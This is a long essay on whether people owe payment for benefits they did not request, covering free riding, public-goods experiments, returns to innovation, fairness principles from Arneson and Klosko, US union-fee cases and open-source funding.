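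These reasons are all practical, and some lawyers doubt that the puzzle exists. Scott Hershovitz, whom Porat quotes, says there is a moral asymmetry between harms and benefits. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg has taken something she had a right to keep, while the neighbour who enjoys a dry field hasn't taken anything from the farmer. Judges arguably treat the two cases alike, since in both they leave the cost with the person who chose to act, the driver or the farmer, rather than with someone who happened to be nearby. Porat himself relies on a similar idea when he says that the benefactor should bear the risk of errors in valuation. If that idea is right, the economists' symmetry gives a reason to encourage useful work, perhaps with a subsidy, but doesn't show that the recipient owes anything.

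### When the gain comes from a wrong

Some philosophers think that an innocent recipient can owe a debt if his gain came from somebody else's wrongdoing. Defenders of this *beneficiary pays principle* have applied it to colonialism, affirmative action and the costs of climate change. Butt defends it with an example adapted from one of its opponents, Robert Fullinwider. A woman hires a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock, and leaves him £1,000 and a note. An enemy of hers swaps the note for another, and the topiarist cuts the hedge next door instead. The man who lives there had wanted a peacock and had written to the same topiarist to order one for £1,000, but forgot to post the letter. He comes home from holiday, is delighted with the hedge, and has the cash ready for the topiarist when the woman comes to his door, explains what happened and asks for the money.

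Butt thinks he should give it to her. Although he didn't choose to receive the benefit, he is choosing to keep it, and Butt finds it inconsistent to condemn the trick but refuse to undo its effects when doing so would leave him no worse off overall. Butt compares someone who does this to a man who says he is sorry that a bully stole a child's ball and threw it over his fence, but won't give the ball back.

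Butt acknowledges that audiences disagree about the peacock case. He suspects that many who reject the duty are really worried about enforcing it, since a state might misjudge how much people valued their hedges and leave them worse off than if nothing had happened. He therefore offers a weaker version, in which the man can deserve blame for keeping the money even if nobody may take it from him. He also limits the principle to cases where the wrongdoer can't put things right himself, and requires payment only until the victim is no longer worse off because of the wrong.

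A rival explanation is that the beneficiary has no special duty to the victim, only a share in the general duty to help people who have had bad luck. Matthew Lindauer and Christian Barry tested this in *Moral Judgment and the Duties of Innocent Beneficiaries of Injustice* (2017) by surveying people about such cases, and concluded that people's judgements support a special duty to the victims of injustice. This is useful evidence because both sides had appealed to intuitions about invented examples, but widespread belief in a duty doesn't settle whether it exists.

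The principle doesn't help the farmer, because nobody has wronged her. The woman with the untidy hedge lost £1,000 to a trick, whereas the farmer spent her money as she intended and got what she paid for. Her neighbour isn't keeping the proceeds of something he condemns, and paying her wouldn't repair an injury. Even a benefactor who ends up out of pocket, as an unlucky book-thrower might, chose to spend the money. Butt recognises that this makes a difference, and says that a duty to pay for unrequested work would need another justification.

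Butt imagines some Girl Guides who want to go camping and spend an afternoon clearing up the park in a square. They then put notes through the residents' doors, asking anyone who feels they have benefited to consider an anonymous donation. Butt agrees with Hume that the Guides shouldn't be able to sue. But he suggests there could be something wrong with giving nothing, even if a resident has no obligation to pay, when the resident has clearly gained by his own reckoning and the work was a real burden on those who did it. The farmer's neighbour could accept this and still keep his £150, since the drain was worth more to the farmer than it cost.

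## The economic view: payment as an incentive, not a debt

Most economists think the point of payment is to get useful work done that wouldn't otherwise happen. The farmer would have dug her drain anyway, so on this view there is no reason to make her neighbour pay.

Suppose a shopkeeper is thinking of having a blocked culvert cleared. The job costs £100. Dry premises are worth £70 to her and £20 to each of five neighbours, so the work is worth £170 in all, and the six of them together would be £70 better off. But she would lose £30, so she leaves the culvert blocked. If each neighbour gave her £6, that would make up the missing £30, and each would still be £14 ahead. (Strictly, she would only break even, so they might add a few pence to give her a reason to bother.)

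Now suppose the clear culvert is worth £120 to her. She will have it cleared whether or not the neighbours pay. If they each give her £6 anyway, she gains £50 instead of £20, and each of them gains £14 instead of £20. The payments move £30 from the five neighbours to her and change nothing else.

The incentive argument doesn't settle the amount either. In the first version, any sum between £6 and £20 from each neighbour would get the culvert cleared. Under Simmons's rule of proportion, each would owe nearly £12, about twice the minimum needed. In the second version, each would owe about £9, even though no payment is needed to get the culvert cleared.

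Cullity lists three features that tend to stop people in the neighbours' position from handing over their £6: what each person gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, his own contribution probably costs him more than it brings him, and his decision has little effect on theirs. A neighbour can keep his money and still enjoy the culvert if the others pay, and his £6 won't get it cleared if they don't. The exception is when the other four have paid and only his £6 is missing, since he would then be giving up £20 to save £6. That exception might save the project when there are five neighbours, but in a group of five thousand hardly anyone could think that his own payment was decisive.

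Cullity distinguishes two possible outcomes when people can benefit from work without paying for it. Some may pay while others ride free, or nobody may pay and the work never happens. In the second case there are no free riders, because there is no work to benefit from, and it is hard to see whom anyone has treated unfairly. So the principle of fairness is least useful where the economic loss is greatest. The second case also motivates most arguments for public funding of research, and the worry that AI developers will do too little work on safety.

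### Before the work and after it

In the first version, the shopkeeper might have the culvert cleared without asking anyone, hoping the neighbours will chip in. A week earlier, there was an excellent economic reason to collect £6 from each of them, but that reason is gone once the work is done, because payment can no longer bring it about. She is £30 out of pocket, and the neighbours may be mean not to chip in, but that is a complaint about fairness or kindness. Nozick's book-thrower, who must stop because he can't collect, is in the same position.

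The incentive argument therefore supports arrangements that people make in advance, because the shopkeeper's decision whether to hire someone depends on what she expects at the time. Patents fit this argument even though they pay inventors after the invention, because inventors know about patents before they start.

Paying now encourages future work. If the neighbours make up the shopkeeper's loss, she may clear the culvert again next year, and somebody who hears about it may mend the lane. But this reason to pay is different from a debtor's. It disappears if the shopkeeper is about to retire and nobody else will hear of the payment, and it applies just as much to a newcomer who gained nothing from the culvert but would like the lane mended. It is also weak for each individual, since one neighbour's £6 does little to change what people in the district expect, and most of the good it does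 goes to others. Each neighbour therefore has an incentive to let the others pay, which is the free rider problem again.

The reply works better for a settled practice than for a single payment. If people in the district always made up such losses, others would rely on the practice, and the neighbours would have a reason to pay for past work to keep it going. But then they would arguably owe the money anyway, because the practice would be a convention much like the one about leaving shoes outside in Cullity's example. And a practice designed purely as an incentive would pay the shopkeeper who gains £70 but not the one who gains £120. Since the neighbours get the same dry premises from both, the payment hardly seems to settle a debt for what they received.

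### Ways to pay

The simplest way to arrange payment is to bargain. Six people can meet and agree on £6 each, and the neighbours then owe the money because they promised it, even if they owed nothing before. Bargaining gets harder when people can hide how much the culvert is worth to them. The shopkeeper has a reason to say it is worth £70 to her even if it is worth £120, and each neighbour has a reason to say he doesn't mind the damp.

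A contract that binds only if enough others join removes one obstacle to contributing. Each neighbour signs a promise to pay £6 on condition that all five sign. Nobody can then lose money on a project that fails, or become what Cullity calls a "sucker", a contributor on whom the others free-ride. Cullity notes that people's dislike of that role can keep them from contributing even when they would gain by it. Since the deal needs every signature, a neighbour who refuses gives up £14.

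One stubborn person can then block the project, or threaten to unless the others take over part of his share. The shopkeeper could ask for only four signatures at £7.50 each, but then each neighbour would prefer to be the fifth, who pays nothing. Kurzban (2001) describes experiments by Chen and Komorita in which one player's pledge bound the whole group to give the same amount, and contributions rose as high as 73% of what the players had. That device is stronger than a contract among willing signatories, who can bind only themselves.

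A subsidy from general taxation doesn't require anyone to sign anything. The council gives the shopkeeper £30, and people at the other end of town, whose cellars never flood, pay as much towards it as her neighbours do. Like Mill's lighthouse levy, this requires only a general duty to pay taxes, or at least a right to collect them, and not a duty to pay because one benefits. Choosing which projects to fund is difficult because a grant for clearing culverts will also go to shopkeepers who would have cleared them anyway, and an official can't easily tell who they are.

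The council could instead charge the five beneficiaries £6 each, but it would need a reason for singling them out. One possible reason doesn't depend on a debt. If those who gain from a project pay for it, nobody ends up worse off, and people have less reason to lobby for projects at other people's expense. But a neighbour who asks why he should pay will probably be told that he benefits, and that answer relies on the disputed duty. Of the five methods, only this one naturally rests on such a duty, though even here a policy reason might replace it.

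Intellectual property can't help with a culvert, but it can help someone who designs a better grating for one. A patent makes the design excludable, so people who want it have to buy a licence, and anyone else can ignore it. The law gives people a duty not to copy the design without permission, which is different from a duty to pay for a benefit that has already reached them.

Unlike the other methods, exclusion prevents some uses that would harm nobody. Smith (2007) explains in *Intellectual Property as Property* that exclusive rights waste more potential use of information than of tangible things, because information is nonrival. If a licence costs £6, a man who values the design at £2 goes without it, although his use would have left nobody worse off. Lemley (2004) argues that this is why the law has traditionally granted exclusive rights in information only as far as necessary to encourage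 invention, and has limited them in time and scope. He complains that courts and legislators increasingly treat these rights as ordinary property.

### What people contribute without being made to

The argument so far assumes that people won't pay unless they have to. Economists have tested this with a game. Each player gets some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in.

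Marwell and Ames ran some of the first such experiments in 1979 and found that people contributed a good deal. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports that later researchers replicated that result under some conditions and found far more free riding under others. Players typically give between a third and two-thirds of their tokens, according to *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments*, and their contributions fall as the game goes on, but not to zero.

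Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tried to explain the decline. They put 140 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained. If all four gave everything, each ended with 32. If three gave everything and the fourth gave nothing, the fourth ended with 44 and the others with 24.

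The students filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, knowing their answers might determine their earnings. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 23% gave nothing, no matter how much the others gave. The rest followed other patterns, such as giving more as the others gave more, but only up to a point, and then giving less. The same students played ten ordinary rounds, with new groups each time, and contributions fell over the rounds in all six sessions.

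Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that contributions would have fallen even without the 23%, because most conditional cooperators like to give slightly less than they expect others to give. The average therefore falls, and people expect less in the next round. This is discouraging for the shopkeeper if she relies on a collecting tin, but conditional contracts look more promising, since many people seem willing to pay if they can be sure that others will.

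The evidence is mixed on Hume's view that the problem gets worse in larger groups. Cullity cites Marwell and Ames, along with Isaac and Walker, as confirming that people's cooperative motives weaken as a group grows. But Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that groups of ten did worse than groups of four when each member's return from a contribution was also smaller. When they held that return constant, size alone made no significant difference. In the 1994 experiments, which mostly paid students in extra course credit, groups of 40 and 100 provided the good more efficiently than groups of four and ten.

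Part of the reason may be that contributing does far more good in a larger group. If a token returns 0.3 to each member, it produces a total of 1.2 in a group of four and 30 in a group of a hundred. Hume's meadow is different because a thousand owners would each get a smaller share of the benefit. A published theorem is more like the token, since a new reader takes nothing from the others. Weimann and Brosig-Koch also conclude from their experiments that large groups are much more likely to act together than people had expected.

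These players chose their contributions before receiving the benefit and without knowing what the others would actually do. The experiments therefore measure willingness to help produce something, which may differ from willingness to pay for it once it exists.

### How much innovators keep

The best-known estimate from outside the laboratory is by the economist William Nordhaus. His *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) estimated the profits that American firms made from their own innovations, and concluded that the firms kept only a minuscule fraction of the gains to society. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports that his 2004 work put the share at around 3%.

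Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap for AI chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026, users wanted $124.50 on average. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that is about $172 billion a year, compared with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion in 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the users who value the tools most, since half would have given them up for about $11. A later survey also found that valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, and the comparison leaves out what businesses pay. Still, the gap is large, and hardly anyone would say that a user who values a chatbot at $500 a month owes its maker the difference between that and the price.

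Other estimates compare a firm's return on its research with the return to society. This is difficult because a firm's research can help other firms, which learn from it, and also hurt them, by taking their customers. If the second effect were large enough, firms would be doing too much research. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) separated the two effects by measuring how similar firms' patents were and how similar their product lines were. Using data on American firms from 1980 to 2015, they estimated that an extra dollar of research returned 58% to society and 14% to the firm. They add that patents do a poor job of closing this gap, which is why governments turn to grants and tax credits.

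Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, estimates an even larger ratio. In his model of American public firms in 2015, research by firms with patents returns 6.24 times as much to society as to the firm. Earlier studies' accounting method gives 2.62 for the same economy, mainly because it counts sales that an innovator takes from rivals as part of its private return. But Okumura finds that without knowledge spillovers, nearly all the research by firms with less than 5% of their market would be worth less to society than it costs. Such firms tend to draw workers away from rivals whose output is worth more relative to its cost. The case for subsidising these firms therefore depends on what others learn from them.

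Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the return to innovation without tracing spillovers from firm to firm. They imagine that the United States stops all innovation for one year, then resumes the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, about 2.7% of national income, but every later advance arrives a year late, which leaves people about 1.8% poorer in each year that follows. Discounted at 5% a year, those losses add up to 36% of a year's income, or roughly 13 times the saving. Jones and Summers explain that a figure like this may be too high for several reasons, such as slow adoption and growth that doesn't come from formal research, and too low for others, such as health gains that national income leaves out. They think the return is very large on any plausible assumptions.

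These numbers support different conclusions. Even if the average return is 13 to 1, the next project could be worthless, and an incentive can only affect the next project. Nordhaus's 3% is an even weaker argument for paying innovators more, since people produced those innovations while keeping only that share. The estimates by Lucking and colleagues and by Okumura are more relevant because they concern the return on additional research. They give a good reason to subsidise more research, but no reason to charge everyone who has gained from past research.

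### Why some spillovers can go unpaid

One might still think innovators should ideally receive the full value of what they do. *Spillovers* (2006), a draft by the legal scholars Brett Frischmann and Mark Lemley, traces this idea to economists since Harold Demsetz, who have seen property rights as a way to make people bear the costs and collect the benefits of their own actions. By this reasoning, an inventor who collects less than the full social value of her invention won't have the right incentive to invent.

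In *Spillovers*, Lemley and Frischmann (2007) reply that society needs to give inventors *some* incentive beforehand, but doesn't need to give them all the benefits and shouldn't particularly want to. In the culvert example, the five neighbours gain £100 between them, and the shopkeeper needs £30 of it to keep the culvert clear. Giving her the other £70 as well would not make it any clearer.

Collecting payment for these benefits could also do harm. Lemley and Frischmann point out that property rights capture benefits imperfectly and cause distortions when a buyer puts the work to productive use. A teacher deciding whether to buy a textbook may consider only what it is worth to her, although her pupils will gain from it too. A publisher who raises the price to charge for the pupils' gains may lose the sale, leaving the pupils with nothing. Frischmann has since argued that the law should distinguish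 between benefits to charge for, benefits to leave alone and benefits to promote.

The weak point of this case is that nobody knows in advance how much incentive is enough. A songwriter might write the same songs for a tenth of the royalties, while a company that spends a billion pounds testing a drug may need most of what it can charge. If lawmakers set the reward too low, they will seldom find out, because they don't see the drugs that companies decide not to develop. That is a reason to be generous when the cost is high and the producer's own gain is uncertain. But even a generous incentive can be much less than everything users gain, so this doesn't restore the producer's claim to the full value of the work.

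Someone who believes in a duty of fairness can accept all of this. Lemley and Frischmann are writing about what will get inventions made, and a neighbour might owe the shopkeeper £9 for reasons unrelated to getting culverts cleared. But if she would have cleared the culvert without the payment, the need for an incentive can't be the reason he owes it.

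## Does it matter whether the recipient could have been left out?

Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, imagines four neighbours who dig a well for their own use and a fifth who does not help. He thinks the four may refuse to give the fifth any water, especially if they asked him to join in and he declined. But if the fifth neighbour does draw water, he owes a share of the burden, which might be labour, money or a limit on how much he uses. Jones, in Simmons's example, was in the same position and chose to draw water, which he carried home at night.

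Klosko reasons that people should normally decide for themselves whether to make sacrifices. The diggers can easily leave E out, so they can leave the decision to him. They can't make him owe them by giving him water anyway. In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Klosko imagines a woman called Beth who has refused to join a similar scheme. She owes its members nothing, even if they bring pitchers of fresh water to her door or connect her plumbing to the well.

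A more valuable good makes no difference. In another of Klosko's examples, Beth will die without a kidney transplant. The members of a cooperative scheme get priority for organs because they have agreed to donate their own. One of them offers Beth a kidney and she refuses it, but the scheme's doctors sedate her and operate. Klosko thinks she has no duty of fairness to the scheme, although it has saved her life. The doctors could have respected her refusal, and it would be odd if overriding it entitled them to charge her.

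Now suppose the four neighbours stop burning coal, and the air on the street becomes clean. E breathes it whatever he decides. The usual conclusion, which Klosko calls the "limiting argument", is that E owes nothing for the clean air because he had no chance to accept or reject it. But his lack of choice can also support the view that he does owe something. The neighbours who gave up coal could not have let E decide whether to receive the clean air, so they did not wrong him by taking that decision away, as the diggers would if they took away a decision they could have left to him.

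E's refusal is also weaker evidence of what he wants than a refusal of well water would be. Someone who turns down well water normally goes without it, so he probably means what he says, whereas E gets clean air even if he refuses it. Klosko illustrates the difference with a version of the kidney case in which Beth wants the transplant, knows that the doctors will operate whatever she says, and refuses only to avoid owing anything. Klosko thinks that in this case she does owe the scheme her cooperation. E may still be telling the truth when he says he never wanted clean air.

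### Whether the producer could have asked

Arneson bases his argument on the choices open to the producer. He assumes that people who provide goods have a right not to be treated unfairly. If a producer could have avoided unfair treatment by withholding the good until the recipient agreed to pay, but handed it over without an agreement, Arneson holds that the producer waived that right and made a gift. If the producer had no feasible way to negotiate, the right was not waived, and the principle of fairness can apply. Arneson observes that negotiation is generally not feasible for public goods and suggests that this may be because they are nonexcludable. He therefore limits the principle to nonexcludable goods.

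The diggers can tell E that he will get no water unless he helps. The sentries who guard the valley against bandits can't make a similar threat to the farmer who stays in bed, because they would have to leave everyone unguarded to carry it out, so he is just as safe if he refuses to help.

But a producer may be able to exclude people without being able to negotiate with them, or the reverse. Rabinowitz's passer-by could have left the unconscious man in the street, so the ambulance ride was excludable, but he couldn't ask the man to pay for it. If the rule exists because producers who could have asked for payment have waived their right to it, this rescuer hasn't waived his. Arneson's principle gives him no claim anyway, because he isn't part of a cooperative scheme, but his ability to withhold help hardly seems to count against him.

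The drain is the opposite case, since the farmer can't leave her neighbour out but can talk to him. If she would lose money by digging alone, he may agree to contribute. But if the drain costs £900 and is worth £1,500 to her, she would lose £600 by not digging. If he knows this, he won't believe a threat to leave both fields wet, so he has little reason to contribute. She could avoid draining his field for free only by leaving her own wet, so it is a stretch to say that she waived a right by going ahead. Her claim still fails under Arneson's principle, but the reason is that she dug alone and for herself, not that the drain was a gift.

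### Goods that nobody can avoid

People cannot avoid consuming some nonexcludable goods. A good has what Arneson calls "No Choice" within a group when a member can consume some of it only if every member does. Clean air has this feature, but an ordinary radio broadcast does not, because people can leave their radios off even though the broadcast is nonexcludable. No Choice is close to what Cullity calls compulsoriness. A published theorem is not compulsory in this sense, and neither is published AI safety work that a developer can ignore.

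Arneson thinks force may be used to make an unwilling recipient pay only if the producers cannot leave him out and he cannot avoid the good. If the producers could leave him out, they should do that instead of charging him. If he could avoid the good and does, they would be charging him for something he isn't getting. A version of the principle that Arneson published in 1982, which Cullity quotes, requires that people either accept the good voluntarily or be unable to accept it voluntarily. Under this version, a person with a radio owes a share of a broadcast's costs only if he listens, while the farmer behind the sentries owes a share even though he never agreed to anything.

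The 1982 version also applies only if the organisers can't attract enough contributors by offering them private benefits. If a hot supper for those on duty would fill the sentry rota at a reasonable cost, the village should provide the supper and leave the reluctant farmer alone. This condition is meant to avoid coercion where something milder would work.

It may seem perverse that the person with less choice should owe more. If a farmer could switch off the sentries' protection like a radio, he would owe nothing once he did so, but because he can't, he owes a night of guard duty. Arneson's defender can reply that a broadcaster loses nothing when someone leaves his radio off, whereas the sentries could withhold protection from one farmer only by withholding it from the whole valley, and one man's preference shouldn't decide whether everyone else is safe.

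This gives the sentries a good reason to keep watching, but it doesn't yet give the farmer a reason to join them. They could keep guarding the valley and respect his refusal by asking nothing of him. To show that he owes a turn, Arneson also needs his claim that it is unfair to enjoy such a good while leaving one's share of the work to others. That the farmer couldn't avoid the protection answers one objection to charging him, that the sentries should have let him choose, but it doesn't by itself show that he owes them anything.

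### The honour-system train

Cullity thinks that whether someone could have been excluded from a benefit is irrelevant to whether free riding on it is unfair. In his example, a town's public transport runs on an honour system, and one passenger rides without paying. In Arneson's version, passengers on a subway train put a dollar in a collection box. The dollar is a fair price, and everyone except one man pays it. The operator could exclude him by installing barriers, but he is still about as clear a free rider as there could be.

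Arneson replies that the passengers receive two goods, the ride and the low fare. The fare can be low because most people are honest and the operator doesn't have to pay for monitoring. No passenger can be denied the low fare while the system lasts, so it is nonexcludable among riders, and the principle of fairness applies to it.

The reply is ingenious, but it gives an odd account of what the fare-dodger does wrong. Suppose barriers and inspectors would raise the fare to $1.50. A passenger who pays a dollar saves 50 cents because the others are honest. The fare-dodger pays nothing, so the low fare saves him nothing on this journey. Arneson could say that the fare-dodger benefits on the days when he does pay, and that each passenger helps to keep the fare down by putting a dollar in the box. But a tourist who dodges the fare on the only journey he will ever make seems just as unfair as a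 commuter who does it, and the tourist has no other journeys on which to benefit from the low fare.

In 1995 Cullity had already rejected a similar reply, that the benefits of a transport scheme with an honesty system are nonexcludable. He objected that excludability would then depend on how people ran a scheme rather than on what it supplied. Elves who formed a cooperative to repair shoes unasked could claim that their repairs were nonexcludable, because forcing repairs on people was essential to their scheme. Arneson partly escapes this objection, since he treats the low fare as a separate good and admits that the ride is excludable. But Cullity also points out that the reply doesn't explain the case of the man who sneaks into a private theatre, and Arneson's version has the same problem if the theatre doesn't rely on trust.

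We can explain more simply what the fare-dodger does wrong. Tosi, discussing a similar train with ticket machines but no barriers, says that the dodger benefits from other people's obedience to a rule he refuses to follow himself. The dodger also chose to board. Leslie Green, a critic of Klosko, observes that people who jump subway turnstiles are free riders but people who walk instead are not. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, answers that this contrast doesn't apply to defence or clean air, because people receive them without having to seek them out and can't do the equivalent of walking.

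Cullity's example therefore refutes the claim that all free riding involves nonexcludable goods. It is less effective against the view that exclusion matters when a benefit arrives uninvited, because the passenger chose to take the ride.

### Books that spill over

Nozick's deliberate book-thrower fails Arneson's test because he could have offered the book for sale or kept it, even if he was throwing books for exercise. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* also describes a man whose books land in people's houses as a side effect of something else he is doing. He can't exclude anyone without giving up that activity, and if the books land in hundreds of houses, he can't practically negotiate with everybody. If nonexcludability were enough to create a debt, the householders would have to pay him.

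Householders can still avoid the benefit by leaving the book unopened, whereas a farmer can't decline protection. Under Arneson's 1982 principle, someone who puts the book out for collection owes nothing. Someone who reads it has accepted the benefit, but he isn't exploiting a cooperative scheme, because there isn't one. The man whose books spill over hasn't followed any rule that he could ask his readers to follow in turn. Cullity doesn't require cooperation, but he would probably treat these books like the treasure in the fisherman's catch.

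A defender of payment can therefore agree with Nozick about both men and still charge the farmer in bed. But the defence then needs conditions besides nonexcludability, and the public address system shows that it needs still more. Taylor points out that the broadcasts are nonexcludable, or at least very hard to keep from one resident, yet it seems wrong to demand a day's work from everyone who hears them. He considers nonexcludability necessary but not sufficient. Defenders usually add that the good must be worth more to the recipient than his share of the burden, and that everyone's share must be fair.

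These additions don't obviously help with the man who would rather spend the day hiking, but Taylor thinks they do if a fair share takes account of what each person gives up. He imagines a public broadcasting service that is worth 10 units to Joan and 10 to Roberta, each of whom pays 5 in tax. Their shares look fair, because they pay the same and gain the same. But suppose Roberta could have spent her 5 on hiking equipment worth 20 to her. Taylor calls the 5 units her accounting cost. Her economic cost includes the benefits she gives up, so it is much higher than Joan's, and he argues that economic costs should be proportional to benefits.

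The effect can be large. Suppose the service needs 10 units of money, and each unit kept is worth 4 to Roberta but 1 to Joan. The broadcasts are worth 10 to each of them, so their economic costs should be equal. Joan therefore pays 8 units and Roberta pays 2, and each gives up something worth 8 to her. Roberta can no longer complain that she would rather go hiking, but Joan may wonder why she should pay four times as much for the same programmes because Roberta has a more rewarding hobby. Somebody would also have to find out what each of them would have done with the money.

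Taylor admits that this doesn't answer one of Nozick's objections. The man who is given the book has nothing better to spend his money on, so his economic cost is already as low as it could be. The defender has to rely instead on the fact that the giver could have asked.

### Leaving people in by choice

Whether a producer can exclude someone depends partly on cost. Klosko notes that particular people could be kept off public roads and pavements, but he counts these as nonexcludable because doing so would usually be far too expensive or inconvenient. He later says much the same of airports. Cost matters to the diggers' position too. If they can put a lock on the well for £20, E can reasonably tell them to do that or stop complaining about people who drink without asking. That is a poor answer if they would need to pay a guard £2,000 a year.

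Sometimes people could exclude others cheaply enough but have a good reason not to. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti calls the resulting goods "socialised goods". Taylor illustrates her idea with security. A state could leave people to hire their own guards, but then the rich would be much safer than the poor, so it provides a police force for everybody. Olsaretti thinks people who receive such a good can owe a share of its cost, just as they can for a naturally nonexcludable good. Health care that is free to the patient is a similar case. Cullity points out that a hospital could treat only those who had paid, but someone who evades the taxes that fund it is still a free rider.

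Arneson is more doubtful, saying that if cooperators could exclude a person but benefit him anyway, he arguably has no enforceable duty to pay. This is plausible when the cooperators had no particular reason to include him, but less so when excluding him would have been unjust, because their only alternative was then to do wrong. American union fees and open-source software show that the answer depends greatly on who decides to include people and why.

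### Union fees

In the United States, a union that wins the support of most workers in a bargaining unit generally negotiates for all of them. An employer could in principle leave non-members out by paying the agreed wage only to members. But the law requires the union to represent non-members fairly, and it may not bargain for higher wages for its members alone.

In *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977), the Supreme Court considered a fee that Detroit teachers had to pay even if they didn't join the union. The court allowed the union to charge objectors for bargaining, administering the contract and handling grievances, but not for unrelated political causes. It reasoned that the fee spread the cost fairly among those who benefited, and that without it employees would have an incentive to free ride, since they would get the benefits of representation whether or not they paid.

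The court overruled that decision in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) by five votes to four. Mark Janus, who worked on child support cases for the state of Illinois, had to pay a union about $535 a year although he disagreed with its positions, including some that it took in bargaining. He said he was not a free rider but more like a person "shanghaied for an unwanted voyage". Without deciding whether he was right about that, the majority held that bargaining with a government is speech on matters of public concern, and that preventing free riding is not a strong enough reason to make people pay for speech they object to. It noted that many groups lobby for veterans or the elderly, and that nobody thinks the government may make every veteran or elderly person pay for the lobbying.

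Unlike a veterans' group, which may ignore veterans who don't join, a union must by law represent non-members. Justice Antonin Scalia made this point in a 1991 case, describing non-members as "free riders whom the law requires the union to carry". Justice Elena Kagan relied on his argument in her dissent in *Janus*. On this view, because the law stops the union from excluding non-members, the state may let it recover the cost of representing them.

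The majority replied that unions seek to be the sole representative because the position gives them a privileged place in negotiations, a benefit the court thought easily outweighed the burden of representing non-members. This resembles Arneson's argument about waiver, since a union that knows the terms and seeks the position anyway can't complain that it has to serve people who don't pay. But the union must either represent the whole unit or give up its position, much as the sentries must either guard the whole valley or go home, and Arneson doesn't think the sentries waive their claims by staying.

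The court also suggested that unions could exclude non-members from part of their work, by charging them for representation in individual grievances or declining to represent them. New York changed its law in 2018 so that public-sector unions no longer had to represent non-members in some individual proceedings. A union can ask a worker facing dismissal to pay before it takes his case, as with E at the well, but a pay rise for the whole unit still goes to members and non-members alike.

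*Janus* applies only to public employees and rests on the constitutional protection of speech, so it doesn't show that Janus owed nothing in fairness. If he sincerely thought the union's demands were bad for him and for the state, he had a good moral case for not paying on almost any of the philosophers' views. A colleague who was delighted with the pay rise and left the union to save the dues would have the same right under *Janus* not to pay, but a much weaker moral case.

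### Open-source software

Open-source developers could exclude people by keeping their software secret or selling it, but they choose to publish it under licences that let anyone use, change and share it without paying. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source programs from scratch would cost about $4.15 billion, and that the cost would be about $8.8 trillion if each firm that used them had to write its own.

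Some maintainers, the people who keep these programs working, now ask companies for money. Members of the Open Source Pledge, which the software company Sentry launched with others in October 2024, commit to paying maintainers at least $2,000 a year for every developer they employ. Sentry said it had given $750,000 that year. Companies also contribute labour. A 2024 survey by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and researchers at Harvard estimated that organisations put about $7.7 billion a year into open-source software, 86% of it as work by their own staff.

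By Arneson's argument, a company that uses a program under such a licence owes its author nothing. The author could have charged for the program but chose not to, so it is a gift. The case is even clearer than the book-thrower's, because the book-thrower never said the book was free. An author who later regrets the decision can ask for help but can't demand payment.

The terms of the pledge also don't resemble those of a debt. A company pays according to how many developers it employs, not which programs it uses or how much they are worth to it, and it chooses which maintainers to pay. That would be a strange way to settle what it owed to particular authors. The pledge makes more sense as a way to share the cost of work that companies want to continue.

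The maintainers have a stronger case for being paid for future work. A program needs repairs for as long as people rely on it, and an author who gave away the first version did not promise to spend weekends repairing it for the next ten years. If several companies pay for the repairs and a rival that depends on them pays nothing, the rival begins to resemble the farmer in bed, and the companies that pay are among those with a complaint against it. But the maintainers could usually charge for new versions, so the repairs are nonexcludable only because the maintainers prefer to keep them free. They may have good reasons, such as wanting students and small charities to have the same software as banks. In that case, Olsaretti's view would favour asking the banks to contribute, but on Arneson's view, the repairs would probably still be a gift.

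Some authors attach conditions instead. Under the GNU General Public License, a company may change a program and use it privately, but if it distributes its version, it must offer the source code to those who receive it. The author can enforce this contribution in kind because the licence sets the condition before anyone uses the program. Others have stopped offering later versions on the same terms. In August 2023 the company HashiCorp moved Terraform, a widely used tool for managing computer infrastructure, to a licence that restricted its use in competing products. HashiCorp could not take back the versions already released, and a group of developers used them to start a free alternative.

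## May we presume that the recipient wants the benefit?

A farmer will get the sentries' protection even if he says he doesn't want it, so his answer is weak evidence of what he wants. Klosko argued in 1987 that for a few goods, producers needn't rely on such answers, because they may presume that everybody wants those goods.

Klosko begins with Nozick's examples of neighbourhood broadcasts and clean streets. People can easily do without these, and Klosko thinks Nozick's argument seems to work only because they can. It does seem wrong to limit someone's freedom in order to give them something they don't need, even if they would gain more than they lost. Klosko calls goods like these *discretionary*.

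A *presumptive* good, by contrast, is one that everyone needs for an acceptable life. Presumptive goods resemble Rawls's primary goods, which people want whatever else they want. Klosko doesn't attempt a full list, but he includes physical security, protection from a hostile environment and the satisfaction of basic bodily needs.

Klosko then replaces Nozick's broadcasts with a more important benefit. A man lives in a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service for men and women, followed by years in the reserves, and enough of them serve to keep the territory safe. The man would rather go about his business. He never agreed to the scheme and did nothing to seek its protection, but Klosko has little doubt that he must do his part. Klosko thinks the man's usual right to choose is overridden because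 the benefit is indispensable.

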